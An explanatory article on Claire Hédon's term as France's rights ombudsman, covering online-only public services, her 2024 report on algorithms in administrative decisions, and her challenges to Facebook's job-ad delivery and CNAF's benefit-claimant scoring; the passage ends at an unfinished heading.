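# Claire Hédon as France's Défenseure des droits (2020–2026) and the rights of people subject to algorithms

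## What could Claire Hédon do as Défenseure des droits, and why did she begin with digital exclusion?

Claire Hédon is a French former journalist and anti-poverty campaigner who headed the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman and equality body. President Emmanuel Macron appointed her on 22 July 2020 for a non-renewable six-year term, and the politician François-Noël Buffet succeeded her on 23 July 2026. Her early work on digital government concerned people who could not complete an online form. Her later work included a 2024 report on algorithms in public services, and cases about Facebook's job adverts and the scoring of claimants at CNAF, the national family benefits fund.

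### What the office can and cannot do

Article 71-1 of the Constitution, added in 2008, establishes the Défenseur des droits. An organic law (a statute that fills in the detail of the Constitution) of 29 March 2011 merged four older authorities into the office and set out its missions. The office defends users of public services, fights discrimination, protects children's rights, oversees the conduct of police and other security forces, and guides and protects whistleblowers. Hédon told a parliamentary inquiry that public services account for more than 80% of the complaints her office handles.

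A complainant usually starts with one of about 660 local delegates, who contacts the administration and tries to mediate. If that fails, the office's lawyers can demand explanations, investigate and issue a decision with recommendations. If the body still does nothing, the Défenseur des droits may enjoin it to act by a deadline and then, as a last resort, publish a special report on its refusal. Hédon went as far as a special report in a dispute over old Treasury bonds. The economy ministry was refusing to repay holders, most of them elderly and some with claims above €100,000, arguing that their claims had expired under a 2008 change in the law. It had never told them about the change. After the special report, the ministry repaid some of them, according to the *Bilan de mandat*, the office's review of her term.

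The office can also give Parliament opinions on bills (61 during her term) and submit legal opinions, called observations, in court cases between other parties (about 800 in French courts). A judge may adopt the reasoning or ignore it. The office cannot annul a decision or order a ministry to withdraw software, and its recommendations to administrations are not binding.

Deputies raised this weakness with Hédon before she took office. At her nomination hearing on 15 July 2020, Pierre Morel-À-L'Huissier, who had just co-written a parliamentary assessment of the office, complained that some prefects, the state's representatives in each département, thought it useless and never answered its requests. He argued that it should issue fewer opinions and get more results. Hédon replied that one had to find out why administrations did not follow recommendations and act accordingly, which was reasonable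 but gave little indication of what she would do.

### What she said she would do

Hédon had studied law and communication and worked at Radio France Internationale, where she presented a programme on migration and then, for fourteen years, one on health. She had also volunteered for 28 years with ATD Quart Monde, a movement against extreme poverty, and had been its president in France since 2015.

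According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, *Compte rendu n° 80* (2020), she told the deputies that she did not want to announce a fixed programme. She did say that she wanted a stronger network of local delegates, systematic follow-up of recommendations, more resources for whistleblowers, and access for everyone to all their rights. She listed internet access, along with water and electricity, among the everyday essentials that the office might work on. She reported that during the spring lockdown people in poverty had struggled to reach administrations because they had no connection or no computer. She added that using a computer is very hard for someone who cannot read, and that digital tools must not become a source of exclusion.

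Algorithms were not among the priorities she gave the deputies, and nobody in the room mentioned them or artificial intelligence. The committee then backed her by 19 votes to 5.

Her years at ATD Quart Monde largely explain this emphasis. At the hearing she described a three-year study that the movement had run with Oxford University in six countries, with people living in poverty as co-researchers. In every country they reported what the study called institutional violence, in which officials mean no harm but the people affected experience their acts as violent. Hédon concluded that one should denounce the system and not the individuals. In the text of her final press conference, published in June 2026, she still described precarity as, above all, difficulty in getting one's rights (Défenseur des droits, 2026). By that definition, a person who cannot get through a benefits portal is poorer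 because of that difficulty as well as the lost money.

### What she inherited from Toubon

Hédon inherited both subjects. In 2019 her predecessor, the former justice minister Jacques Toubon, had published a report on dematerialisation, the French term for moving administrative procedures online, often while counters and telephone lines close. He recommended a law to ensure that no procedure would be available only online.

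In May 2020, weeks before Hédon arrived, the office and CNIL, the data protection authority, published *Algorithmes: prévenir l'automatisation des discriminations*, on how automated systems can discriminate. Some terms from that debate recur throughout the office's later work. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns inputs into a result, such as the formula that calculates a benefit from income and number of children. A learning system derives at least some of its rules from past examples, so one trained on the files of an employer who mostly hired men may go on favouring men. A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as a purchase that may reveal someone's sex or an address that may hint at their origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate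 justification.

Deleting "sex" or "origin" from an algorithm's database does not guarantee equal treatment, because proxies for them remain in the other data. The resulting discrimination can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

Hédon could have started with algorithms but chose online portals, and the office's publications followed that order. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2021* (2022) opens by presenting dematerialisation as a risk for everyone. The following year's report, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2022*, includes a short feature on artificial intelligence at the end of its discrimination chapter.

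### Online as an addition

Hédon settled her position in February 2022, in a follow-up to Toubon's report of three years earlier. She argued that online procedures must be offered alongside counters, post and telephone, and never replace them. This was partly for the sake of people without the equipment or skills to go online. But she also argued that portals shift work onto all users, who now have to do much of what an official used to do, such as scanning documents, choosing the right category and noticing when something has gone wrong.

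Hédon did not oppose online services themselves. In its review of her term, the Défenseur des droits accepts that a simple portal that works can benefit everybody, as long as users can also reach a person who can recognise when the portal has failed and act on it.

The government justifies online procedures by their convenience and scale. In 2018, its "Action publique 2022" programme set the goal of putting all administrative procedures online by 2022, and an online form does save many people a trip and a queue. For those who struggle with online procedures, the government built up France Services, a network of local desks where staff help visitors. This partly answers Hédon's objection, but the staff often help visitors fill in the online form, and Hédon wanted people to be able to complete procedures without it.

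### How many people have trouble?

The office's figures come mainly from its own survey. The polling company Ipsos telephoned 5,030 randomly selected people aged 18 to 79 in metropolitan France between October 2024 and January 2025, using much the same questionnaire as in 2016. In the Défenseur des droits' *Relations des usagers avec les services publics* (2025), 61% of respondents reported difficulties with administrative procedures, up from 39% in 2016. In the previous five years, 23% had given up claiming something they were entitled to, and 70% of those blamed the complexity of the procedure.

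The office's review of Hédon's term also says that more than half of people cannot complete online procedures alone, which slightly overstates the data. In the survey, 49% managed alone, 36% needed occasional help, 8% could not manage without support, and 7% avoided online procedures by choice.

The comparison over time is also imperfect, because respondents could answer "rarely" in 2016 but not in 2024. The 39% for 2016 includes 18% who chose "rarely". Without that option, some of them would presumably have said "never", which would pull the 2024 figure down, so the change in wording probably does not explain the rise. It may well explain why the share of people who had had trouble resolving a problem with a public service fell from 54% to 42%, since 20% had answered "rarely" to that question in 2016. The office's hypothesis is that going online made problems easier to solve for confident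 users and procedures harder for others. That could also be true, but the fall is weak evidence for it.

The survey cannot isolate the effect of the portals. Only 28% of people who often struggle with paperwork manage online procedures alone, against 66% of those who never have difficulties. It is hard to tell from this which difficulty causes the other, or whether low income and little schooling cause both. The best support for Hédon's counters is probably that 72% of people who went in person to sort out a problem got it solved, compared with 56% of those who wrote a letter, though the two groups may have had different problems.

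Other polling is more positive. Lévy, Potéreau and colleagues (2025) found in *Baromètre des services publics* that users were broadly satisfied with public services and with how easy they were to reach, though some services had room for improvement. A large minority can still have difficulty when most users are satisfied, and Hédon's argument was mostly about that minority.

### MaPrimeRénov': a grant behind a login

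MaPrimeRénov' is the state's main grant for home energy renovation, and Anah, the national housing agency, runs it. Applicants had to create an online account. In 2021 and 2022, more than 500 people complained to the Défenseur des droits that they could not open a file, upload documents or correct an entry, and that they could not reach a person for help. Many already had Anah's permission to start work and had hired builders, but the grant of several thousand euros did not arrive. Some borrowed from banks or relatives to pay the bills. A deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale describes others who put off replacing a broken boiler.

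Hédon published recommendations to Anah on 17 October 2022. The agency set up a dedicated team and worked with France Services, and the government later allowed people to complete the online application at a France Services desk. Her office considers this to meet part of what it asked for.

The government had a respectable defence. The scheme had helped more than 1.4 million users, and 500 complaints are few by comparison. An earlier ministerial reply, also on the Assemblée nationale site, presented the platform as the way to expand the scheme quickly. It cited a survey in which 86% of respondents were satisfied with processing times and 66% said they would not have renovated without the grant. But respondents also rated the amount of the grant, so they seem to have received it, and the survey would have missed anyone stuck at the account-creation screen.

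### Arpège: a fault behind the counter

With Arpège, the problem was in the administration's own software, so digital skills did not protect people. The health insurance system uses Arpège to process sick leave and work accidents and to calculate and pay the daily allowance. In *Dysfonctionnements du logiciel ARPEGE CPAM de Loire-Atlantique et de Vendée*, the deputy Julie Laernoes told the health minister that local insurance funds in these two western départements had tested Arpège from October 2024 as a replacement for an older tool that staff considered obsolete. Another local deputy, Jean-Michel Brard, said in *Versement des indemnités journalières en Loire-Atlantique et en Vendée* that a national rollout was to follow.

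The deputy Pierre Henriet wrote in *Dysfonctionnements du logiciel Arpège* that the software failed on some of the most delicate files, those for part-time work for medical reasons, accidents at work and occupational disease. The CGT, a trade union with members in the funds, said thousands of people lost their sick pay. In testimony attached to a motion that the Assemblée nationale published, one woman wrote that she could not pay her rent or electricity and expected eviction within months.

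Members of Parliament and a users' group took the matter to Hédon. The Défenseur des droits reports that she secured a commitment from the national health insurance fund not to extend the trial to the rest of the country. This was a clear result for an office that can only recommend, but it is harder to say how much of it was due to her, because unions, deputies and the people affected were all pressing for the same thing.

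### ANEF: when the residence permit depends on the portal

The largest case by far concerns ANEF, the online service through which foreigners must apply for most kinds of residence permit. Foreigners' rights made up 41% of complaints to the office in 2025 (Défenseur des droits, 2026) and over 40% in early 2026. ANEF's faults were prominent among these complaints.

The worst of these faults is the late delivery of certificates extending a person's right to stay. If a residence permit expires while the prefecture is still examining the renewal, the prefect must issue a certificate through the portal and renew it until there is a decision. When it arrives late, people who have lived legally in France for years cannot prove to an employer that they still have the right to stay, and some lose their jobs.

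The office had sent the interior minister recommendations on foreigners' access to prefectures on 10 July 2020, days before Hédon's appointment. The reply came a year later, and Hédon called it unsatisfactory in a June 2022 letter (Défenseur des droits, 2022). Ten associations eventually sued, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the office for observations.

In *Fédération des acteurs de la solidarité et autres*, decided on 5 May 2026, the Conseil d'État held that the minister had acted unlawfully in refusing to fix seven problems. Applicants could not apply on more than one ground at a time, even though a refusal on the first ground can lead to an order to leave the country. They could not report a change of address or add new documents unprompted. The system blocked some renewals because an official had forgotten to record the return of the old card, and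 applicants had no way to flag the mistake. Certificates came late, and social security rules did not list them as proof of legal residence. The certificate confirming a favourable decision did not mention the rights it carried, so some holders could not work.

In its defence, the ministry pointed out that its contact centre had taken 980,000 calls in 2024. It had also just assigned the equivalent of 500 full-time staff to the prefectures, a 20% increase, and promised automatic renewal of certificates within weeks. The court found these measures useful but too recent to judge. On late certificates, the court relied on testimony from the associations, and the minister had produced no statistics to rebut it.

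The associations lost on another point, as the judges found no general failure in the help available to applicants or in the fallback that lets people apply in person when they cannot apply through the portal. They held that the state may make an online procedure compulsory if users keep normal access to the service and can exercise their rights. For residence permits, this requires support and a fallback, but not a counter open to anyone who prefers one. The office regards the ruling as largely in line with its analyses, which is fair on the faults. But French law still requires less than Hédon asked for, which was that online procedures never replace the other channels.

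The state had six months from notification to correct six of the faults, and has twelve months to correct the fault concerning multiple applications. In July 2026, the deputy Tristan Lahais asked the interior minister for a timetable and a budget in *Fin des dysfonctionnements de l'Anef*.

### What a 70% rise in complaints can show

Complaints to the office rose by more than 70% in Hédon's six years, and she expected nearly 200,000 in 2026, but this increase is a poor measure of digital harm. Complaints had been rising long before she took office, from 42,000 in 2011, across the four bodies that became the Défenseur des droits, to 102,000 by the time of her nomination hearing. Some of the increase also came from more people learning about the office, which Hédon set out to make better known and which opened a discrimination hotline in 2021 and another line in 2024.

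Much of the rest probably comes from complaints about foreigners' rights. If total complaints stood at 100 in 2020 and 170 at the end, this field's 41% share of the later figure would be about 70, as large as the entire increase. Some of those complaints would have come in anyway, so the field's contribution to the increase is smaller, but it is unlikely to be minor. The portal is only part of the cause of those complaints, since the ministry's own remedy included a lot more staff.

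The count of complaints also misses some problems. In the office's survey, 11% of people who had followed up with an administration about a problem gave up without resolving it, and someone who cannot complete an online form may also be unable to file a complaint about it.

Complaints are much better at showing how a system fails. Several hundred people stuck at the same upload screen point to a defect that an 86% satisfaction rate does not show. But people can only complain about faults they notice. Someone locked out of ANEF knows it at once, while someone an algorithm selected for a benefits check may never learn that it was involved.

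## What did the 2024 report on algorithms in public services find and recommend?

In November 2024 Hédon published her main work on algorithms, *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics*, a report on decisions that administrations make about named people with the help of software. She had much less evidence from complaints than she had for online portals. The report explains that the Défenseur des droits receives few complaints on the subject because people contest the result of a decision and cannot see the process behind it.

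Her staff therefore worked mainly from court rulings, legal scholarship, computer science research and earlier studies by CNIL and the Conseil d'État, along with the few complaints they had. Hédon thought the subject urgent because administrations that had moved their forms online were now automating decisions too. More than five years had also passed since Parliament relaxed an old ban on fully automated decisions, and she wanted to know whether the accompanying safeguards were working.

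Hédon's office accepts that automation can have benefits. It says software can handle more information than an official and decide faster. It also accepts that officials are not always neutral, and that writing an algorithm forces an administration to spell out its criteria. It gives the example of nursery places, which local authorities could previously allocate by methods that parents could not follow.

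### From a ban to a conditional permission

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred administrations from making decisions about individuals by computer alone. Senator Jacques Thyraud, who reported on the bill, did not want automatic judgment to replace human judgment in cases that called for nuance or even delicacy.

In 2018 the government argued that this was too strict. A human adds nothing to the calculation of income tax, it said, and precise rules already govern many of the decisions that administrations take in bulk. Parliament kept the ban in principle for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but let administrations take them on four conditions:

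- The administration must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and give the main elements needed to understand it.
- The administration must keep control of the system.
- A human must deal with any appeal to the administration.
- The system must not use sensitive data, a category that covers health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, among other things.

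The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the Constitution, approved the change in June 2018 but added a limit. An administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible for it. The Council reasoned that the administration must be able to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. This rules out a system that keeps rewriting itself unchecked, but apparently not one that learned its rules from data and that staff then validated.

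The condition on sensitive data leaves out some characteristics covered by discrimination law, including sex, family situation, poverty and place of residence, because European data protection law does not class them as sensitive. A fully automated decision could use the fact that someone is a single parent and still meet the condition.

### When does an official really decide?

These conditions apply only to fully automated decisions, which rest solely on the algorithm's output. In a partly automated decision, an official decides and the output is one element. The Défenseur des droits gives income tax as an example of full automation and a département's disability compensation allowance as an example of partial automation. An administration that can point to an official in the process may therefore use data it otherwise could not, such as health data. So people's protection depends on whether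 that official really makes the decision.

European data protection authorities require human intervention to be more than a symbolic gesture. The person must have the authority to change the result (a right the organisation recognises) and the competence to do so (the knowledge and practical means). The legal scholar Winston Maxwell adds that they must know how the system works and where it fails, and must actually think about the case, including whether it is unusual. In Hédon's view, an official who always clicks "validate" without checking has not intervened, and the decision is fully automated whatever the administration calls it. She counts it as intervention when an official does the same task separately and then chooses between the two results, or when an exam supervisor checks the video before confirming suspected cheating flagged by monitoring software.

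Hédon doubted that much of the human intervention in French administrations meets this standard. Administrations often install these systems to save time and sometimes staff, which leaves officials little opportunity to check the results. Officials who see the system's answer first also find it hard to move away from it (anchoring bias), and they trust the machine more than their own judgment (automation bias).

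Maxwell's point about blame is probably the most persuasive, because it applies even to officials who do not trust the system. Only officials who override it may have to justify their decision to a superior, and if they are wrong, they look more at fault than those who wrongly followed it. French law does not make clear who is liable in such cases, which gives officials more reason to be cautious.

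Automation bias is hard to measure. The Conseil d'État regards the rate at which officials approve a system's results as one of the main signs of this bias. But officials would also approve nearly everything if the system were nearly always right, and Hédon's office concluded that one has to look at the conditions in which they work.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether the bank lends, even if someone at the bank formally decides. Hédon's office suggested that French law might need clarifying as a result, and raised the question of whether CNAF's risk scores are also automated decisions.

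### Affelnet: a grade of 0.000

Affelnet places pupils in a lycée at about the age of 15 and handles hundreds of thousands of pupils a year. It gives points to each of a pupil's choices, based on factors such as the order of the choices and the pupil's grades. In law, the algorithm only helps a senior official of the académie, the regional education authority, who makes the decision with the assistance of a commission.

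In the first round of 2021, one girl was refused all her choices. Her parents were surprised, given her grades, and asked for the information behind the decision. Her points sheet showed 0.000 for school results. The académie then corrected what the Défenseur des droits calls a gross administrative error. The académie argued that a zero could mean a pupil had been exempt or absent, but Hédon's office replied that this would be so exceptional that someone should have checked. The office also asked what the commission had done, and the académie sent nothing to show that the commission had intervened or given an opinion. In June 2023 the office concluded that the decision had been fully automated.

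The algorithm seems to have worked correctly here, since a pupil with no points for grades should rank low. The fault was in the data, so publishing the source code would not have revealed it. The parents found it because they saw their own daughter's figures.

In the 2024 report, Hédon's office went further and said that Affelnet decisions may have been fully automated on a massive scale, at least for some pupils, and may still be. This is a lot to infer from one file, but the best argument for it is that the error in that file was so easy to catch. A commission that missed a zero for a whole year's work is unlikely to have studied the files of pupils whose points looked normal. The académie also had good reason to produce evidence of human review and produced none.

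But people do overlook obvious errors in files they have read, and missing records may only show poor record-keeping. The case also comes from a single académie, and each one sets its own priorities. It is good evidence that nobody checked this girl's points, fair evidence of how that académie usually worked, and weak evidence about the rest of France. The report does not include a count of how often commissions in several académies changed a placement, which would be far more informative.

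### Parcoursup: 14,777 applications in a month

The evidence is stronger for Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to the first year of higher education. Applicants enter their choices, each course ranks the applications it receives, and the platform matches the rankings with the choices. The dispute is about the ranking, for which each course's commission may use a tool from the ministry or a local algorithm. The Constitutional Council held in 2020 that no decision on an application may rest exclusively on an algorithm, and that the commission and then the head of the institution must assess the merits of each application.

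In 2018 the law degree at the university Paris I received 14,777 applications, and the one at Paris II received 13,084. The commissions that review them have about a month. Spending five minutes on each Paris I application would take about 1,230 hours, or nine people reading full time for four weeks, and commission members are teachers with other work to do.

Senator Jacques Grosperrin told a Senate committee in 2019 that after the algorithm had produced a first ranking at another university, Paris Descartes, the commission looked at about 600 files from local applicants and the top 100 from elsewhere. If he was describing the law degree, which had received 9,841 applications the year before, people looked at about 7% of the files. No human assessed the others, although the Council's ruling requires a human to assess every application. Hédon's office did not blame the commissions, whose task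 it considered partly impossible.

Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective political science school, shows how much a local algorithm's design can matter. The ministry's tool relies on grades, but the sociologist Vincent Tiberj designed one for the school that also considers the gap between a pupil's grades and the class average, which works against lycées that inflate grades or have very uniform classes. It gives extra weight to pupils on state scholarships and those from lycées in the "cordées de la réussite", a scheme that encourages disadvantaged pupils to aim for higher education.

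In 2023, pupils from the scheme made up 19% of those shortlisted with Tiberj's algorithm, compared with 3% with the ministry's tool. The share of scholarship holders was 12% against 5%, and that of pupils from overseas France was 8.5% against 3.5%. Some of the difference arises because the algorithm directly favours scheme pupils and scholarship holders, and the figures do not separate this from the effect of comparing pupils with their classmates. The figures support the office's point that setting up such a tool is a political choice as well as a technical one. Most institutions use the ministry's tool, often because they lack the time or skills to build another.

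### What administrations must disclose

The code on relations between the public and the administration (CRPA) requires the administration to disclose when an algorithm contributed to a decision, whether the decision was fully or partly automated. The decision must include a notice that an algorithm contributed to it and that the person can ask for more information. If they ask, the administration must explain in understandable terms how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters, with any weights, it applied to their case.

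Administrations with more than 50 full-time staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Several observers cited by the Défenseur des droits say this obligation has gone largely unfulfilled since 2016. The exceptions include France Travail, the employment agency, and the départements of Ille-et-Vilaine and Val-d'Oise. Pellissier and Wagener (2025) also judged the right to information ineffective in their empirical study, *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*.

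The law provides no penalty for failing to publish, and the only sanction for breaching these duties is that a fully automated decision is void if it lacks the notice. People can ask the Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents, for an opinion, but it cannot force an administration to comply. It may also accept a claim of secrecy, as it did for CNAF's current scoring model. When a private company owns the software, the administration needs the company's consent to release the code. Parcoursup has its own exemption to protect the secrecy of the commissions' deliberations, which covers both the explanation to applicants and the publication of the rules.

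Some requests fail simply because people do not cite the relevant articles of the CRPA and the official who opens the letter does not recognise what they are asking for. The Défenseur des droits notes that this happened in the Affelnet case.

The duty to disclose is harder to meet with learned models, because it covers the weights applied to the person's own case. CNIL defines a parameter as a property the system has learned from its training data, such as the weight of each neuron in a network. According to Maxwell, the exact weighting of the parameters "will remain a mystery", though some methods can give an approximation. A claimant wants to know how much their income or age counted. A developer can print every number in a neural network, but a claimant could not work this out from a list of millions of numbers, and in a complex network one can usually only estimate it.

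Hédon's office concluded that it is doubtful whether administrations may use learning systems even for partly automated decisions. That conclusion probably does not hold for every learned model. The Austrian employment agency's score for jobseekers, which the report discusses elsewhere, came from statistical regressions, a simpler method where each factor has a readable weight. Once the analysis was public, critics could see that being a woman lowered the score, and that having children lowered it further for women but not for men.

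### What Hédon recommended

Her most important recommendation was that the government set binding criteria for human intervention. The criteria would specify when an official intervenes, what the official checks and what they consider besides the algorithm's result. The administration would define these points, and the time and staff needed, before using the system, and could then test whether the intervention works. The Conseil d'État had proposed non-binding criteria in 2014.

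If the government did not do this, Hédon suggested that it consider a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner, which is based on the algorithm's result, regardless of the official's role. A result is "directly applicable" if it is clear enough to need no interpretation, precise enough to fit the person's situation, and complete enough to leave no discretion. The rules for fully automated decisions would automatically apply to such results. Affelnet would probably fall under these rules, since its ranking already determines who gets which place.

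This has the great advantage that nobody needs to find out what an official was thinking. But it would treat an official who carefully rechecks each result the same as one who only clicks to approve it, so administrations would have less reason to pay for careful checks. It would also extend the ban on sensitive data to many more decisions. Social services routinely handle information about disability, so a département could be barred from using software to calculate a disability allowance.

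Hédon asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, to define sensitive data clearly, and called for a debate on whether the ban still makes sense. The courts have not settled what counts as sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice has tended to include data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly, while the Conseil d'État has tended to hold that the mere fact that someone has a disability is not health data.

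On transparency, she asked the government to introduce a penalty for administrations that do not publish their rules and to run a national census of which ones comply. She also wanted a right to an explanation for every individual decision that an algorithm helps to make, whereas the EU AI Act grants one only for high-risk systems. Her other proposals included template letters for people requesting information, training for the officials who receive them, and tools that let users change an input such as their age and see how the result changes.

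The penalty and the census would be the easiest of these to put into practice, because anyone can check whether a web page exists. They would not have helped the girl with the 0.000, who needed an explanation of the decision in her own case.

### Parcoursup after the report

A parliamentary mission whose findings the Assemblée nationale published in February 2026 considered Parcoursup a technical success compared with earlier systems, but noted continuing criticism of its opaque selection criteria. In late September that year, pupils began blockading schools over class sizes, timetables and teacher numbers, and Parcoursup became one of their targets. According to Carbonnet (2026), in *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »*, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, responded to the pressure on 4 October by writing to his ministers to ask for more transparency on the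 platform, and between 400 and 500 schools were still blocked the next day.

On 26 October the government promised a new system to replace Parcoursup (Ministère de l'Education nationale, *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe*, 2026). *Les lycéens ont gagné* (Boero, 2026) reports that the system should be ready for the 2028 admissions round and that applicants in 2027 will receive clear explanations of refusals. These explanations could come close to the right to an explanation that Hédon wanted, at least for one procedure, if they tell applicants how the local algorithm ranked them.

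Some specialists think the Parcoursup platform gets too much of the blame. In *Parcoursup*, written for the Société informatique de France (the French computing society), Alayrangues (2026) compares the platform to a thermometer that measures the state's failings towards young people. Interviewed by Salem (2026) in *Parcoursup rend visible la violence et les inégalités du système éducatif français*, Tiberj argues that the deeper problem is how early French schools settle a pupil's path. He also defends selection algorithms as a way to open up access.

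Hédon's successor, François-Noël Buffet, returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 in the office's annual children's rights report, which was about digital life. Work on the report had begun under Hédon, according to ASH's *Numérique*, and *Droits des enfants à l'ère numérique*, on the official site Vie publique, says more than 2,700 children and young people were consulted. In a recommendation on school and university places, quoted in LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026), Buffet asked the education ministries to guarantee effective human intervention in school placement and to ensure that the criteria of local Parcoursup algorithms are actually published. Both requests follow from Hédon's report.

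He also asked them to stop using an applicant's lycée as a criterion, which would prevent a course from favouring applicants from prestigious lycées. Taken literally, the request would also prevent Sciences Po Bordeaux from favouring applicants from lycées in the "cordées de la réussite".

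## How did Hédon challenge particular algorithms?

On 3 October 2025 Hédon sent the Conseil d'État observations against CNAF's automated scoring of benefit claimants, and on 10 October she decided that Facebook's distribution of job advertisements discriminated by sex. CNAF does not tell claimants their scores, and a woman cannot complain about a job advertisement that Facebook never showed her, so associations had to look for evidence that the people affected did not have. Another case concerned click workers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling images.

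### Facebook: a job advertisement that mostly men see

The campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, jointly complained to the Défenseur des droits about what happens after an employer places an advertisement.

A job advertisement can reach mostly men even if the employer does not target by sex. The employer defines an audience, such as adults in France, but the budget covers only a fraction of them, so Facebook's software chooses who sees the advertisement. Such software usually uses past clicks to predict who will respond. If men have clicked on advertisements for garage jobs more often, it shows the next such advertisement to more men. Women then have fewer chances to click, which skews the data further towards men. Hiding users' sex from the software would not reliably stop this, because the pages they follow can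 indicate their sex.

Global Witness tested the system by placing its own job advertisements without asking Facebook to favour either sex. About nine in ten of the people shown the mechanic advertisement in France were men. Chance is a very unlikely explanation unless only a handful of people saw the advertisement. The test, which required no access to Facebook's code, is stronger evidence of the imbalance than of its cause. Facebook auctions its advertising space, so if other companies pay more to reach women, a cheap advertisement may be shown to more men even without any prediction about who wants to be a mechanic.

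Those results came from the complainants. In her own decision, Hédon found that the system for distributing job offers "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to the translation in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. She classed this as indirect discrimination, which is slightly odd because treating people differently because of their sex would normally be direct discrimination. The label matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Meta, Facebook's parent company, could argue that employers pay to reach people who are likely to respond. But past clicks partly reflect which jobs men and women already do, so women who would apply for jobs mostly done by men may never see the vacancies.

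Hédon recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France ensure that job advertisements do not discriminate, and gave them three months to tell her how. Meta answered in early November that it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The decision, which news reports called a ruling, did not oblige Meta to change anything. The complainants said it appeared to be the first time a European regulator had found that a social media platform's algorithm discriminates by gender.

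### CNAF: how a score leads to a check

CNAF pays benefits through local funds, the CAFs. Fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked it to stop scoring claimants. CNAF did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal. In October 2024 the organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal. Ten more have since joined them, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

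Every month the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates the risk that CNAF has overpaid a household by more than €600 over more than six months. The CAFs receive lists of high-scoring files, ranked by score, and inspectors work from them. In 2021 they carried out 254,158 such checks, on about 1.9% of claimant households. In *Mémoire en réplique* (2025), the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, says most were home visits, in which an inspector can look through documents and question neighbours.

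Not all overpayments involve fraud. The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) gives the example of a mother who was accused of fraud and told to repay more than €17,000 because she had not declared regular help from relatives. She had spent the money on costs related to her child's disability, and nothing on the forms indicated that she had to declare it. Her case did not concern scoring, but a system that looks for overpayments will pick up honest mistakes like hers as well as deliberate fraud.

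CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its code. The model combines two calculations, one for months in which CNAF pre-filled claimants' income and one for months in which it did not. Each variable has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of an overpayment compared with a reference category. For pre-filled months, *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026) gives a ratio of 2.9 for a household that receives over €1,400 a month in benefits and 2.1 for one with a child over 19. If a household with neither characteristic had a 5% risk (odds of 1 to 19), the same household with both would have odds about six times as high (2.9 × 2.1) and a risk of about 24%.

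Other variables that raise the score include a partner without work, two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income benefit (RSA), and the in-work benefit for people on low pay. None of these has a dramatic effect alone, but poorer households tend to have several at once.

CNAF's statisticians measured the result for the previous model in October 2025. The claimants obtained their study through organisations that sit on CNAF's AI ethics committee:

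| Household | Share of all claimants | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. That is hard to accept, since CNAF's own statistics department produced it and it covers all claimants in 2024. But the study does not show how often the checks found an overpayment in each group, which is needed to judge whether the extra checks are justified.

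### Is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The claimants rely on the 2023 credit-score ruling that Hédon's office had raised in its 2024 report. In that ruling, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly because the scoring company, Schufa, could otherwise have avoided the rules by leaving the formal refusal to the bank. CNAF's process is similar in that software calculates a risk and an official then takes the formal step.

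CNAF replies that the score does not determine who is inspected, since 37% of households with scores above 0.9 had not had a check 12 months later. The claimants answer that the other 63% had, compared with 28% of those scoring between 0.6 and 0.7. CNAF's figure shows that a high score does not trigger a check automatically. But a CAF with too few inspectors would produce the same result, so the figure does not establish that an official looked at the unchecked files and decided against inspection. In a study that CNAF itself commissioned, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to take a file's selection as a presumption of fraud.

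CNAF also argued that a check has no significant effect on people because it only requires them to answer an inspector's questions. Hédon rejected this in her observations. She accepted that checking entitlement is legitimate, but wrote that checks are intrusive and worrying, and can make claimants feel they are under suspicion.

If the score is a decision under EU law, CNAF needs an exception. French law has one for individual administrative decisions, but the claimants say it does not apply because French law treats a score as only a preparatory step. CNAF says that a decision under the GDPR must also be an administrative decision in French law, and the claimants answer that EU law has its own definition. The claimants' reading is consistent with the Schufa ruling, but, oddly, it would allow an administration to send out a fully automated refusal while barring it from using a decisive score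 to prepare a decision that an official then takes.

Notes from CNAF's ethics working group in November 2025 describe the risk of litigation over targeting models in Europe as high and a debate on random checks as hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025).

### Is the targeting proportionate, and is it discriminatory?

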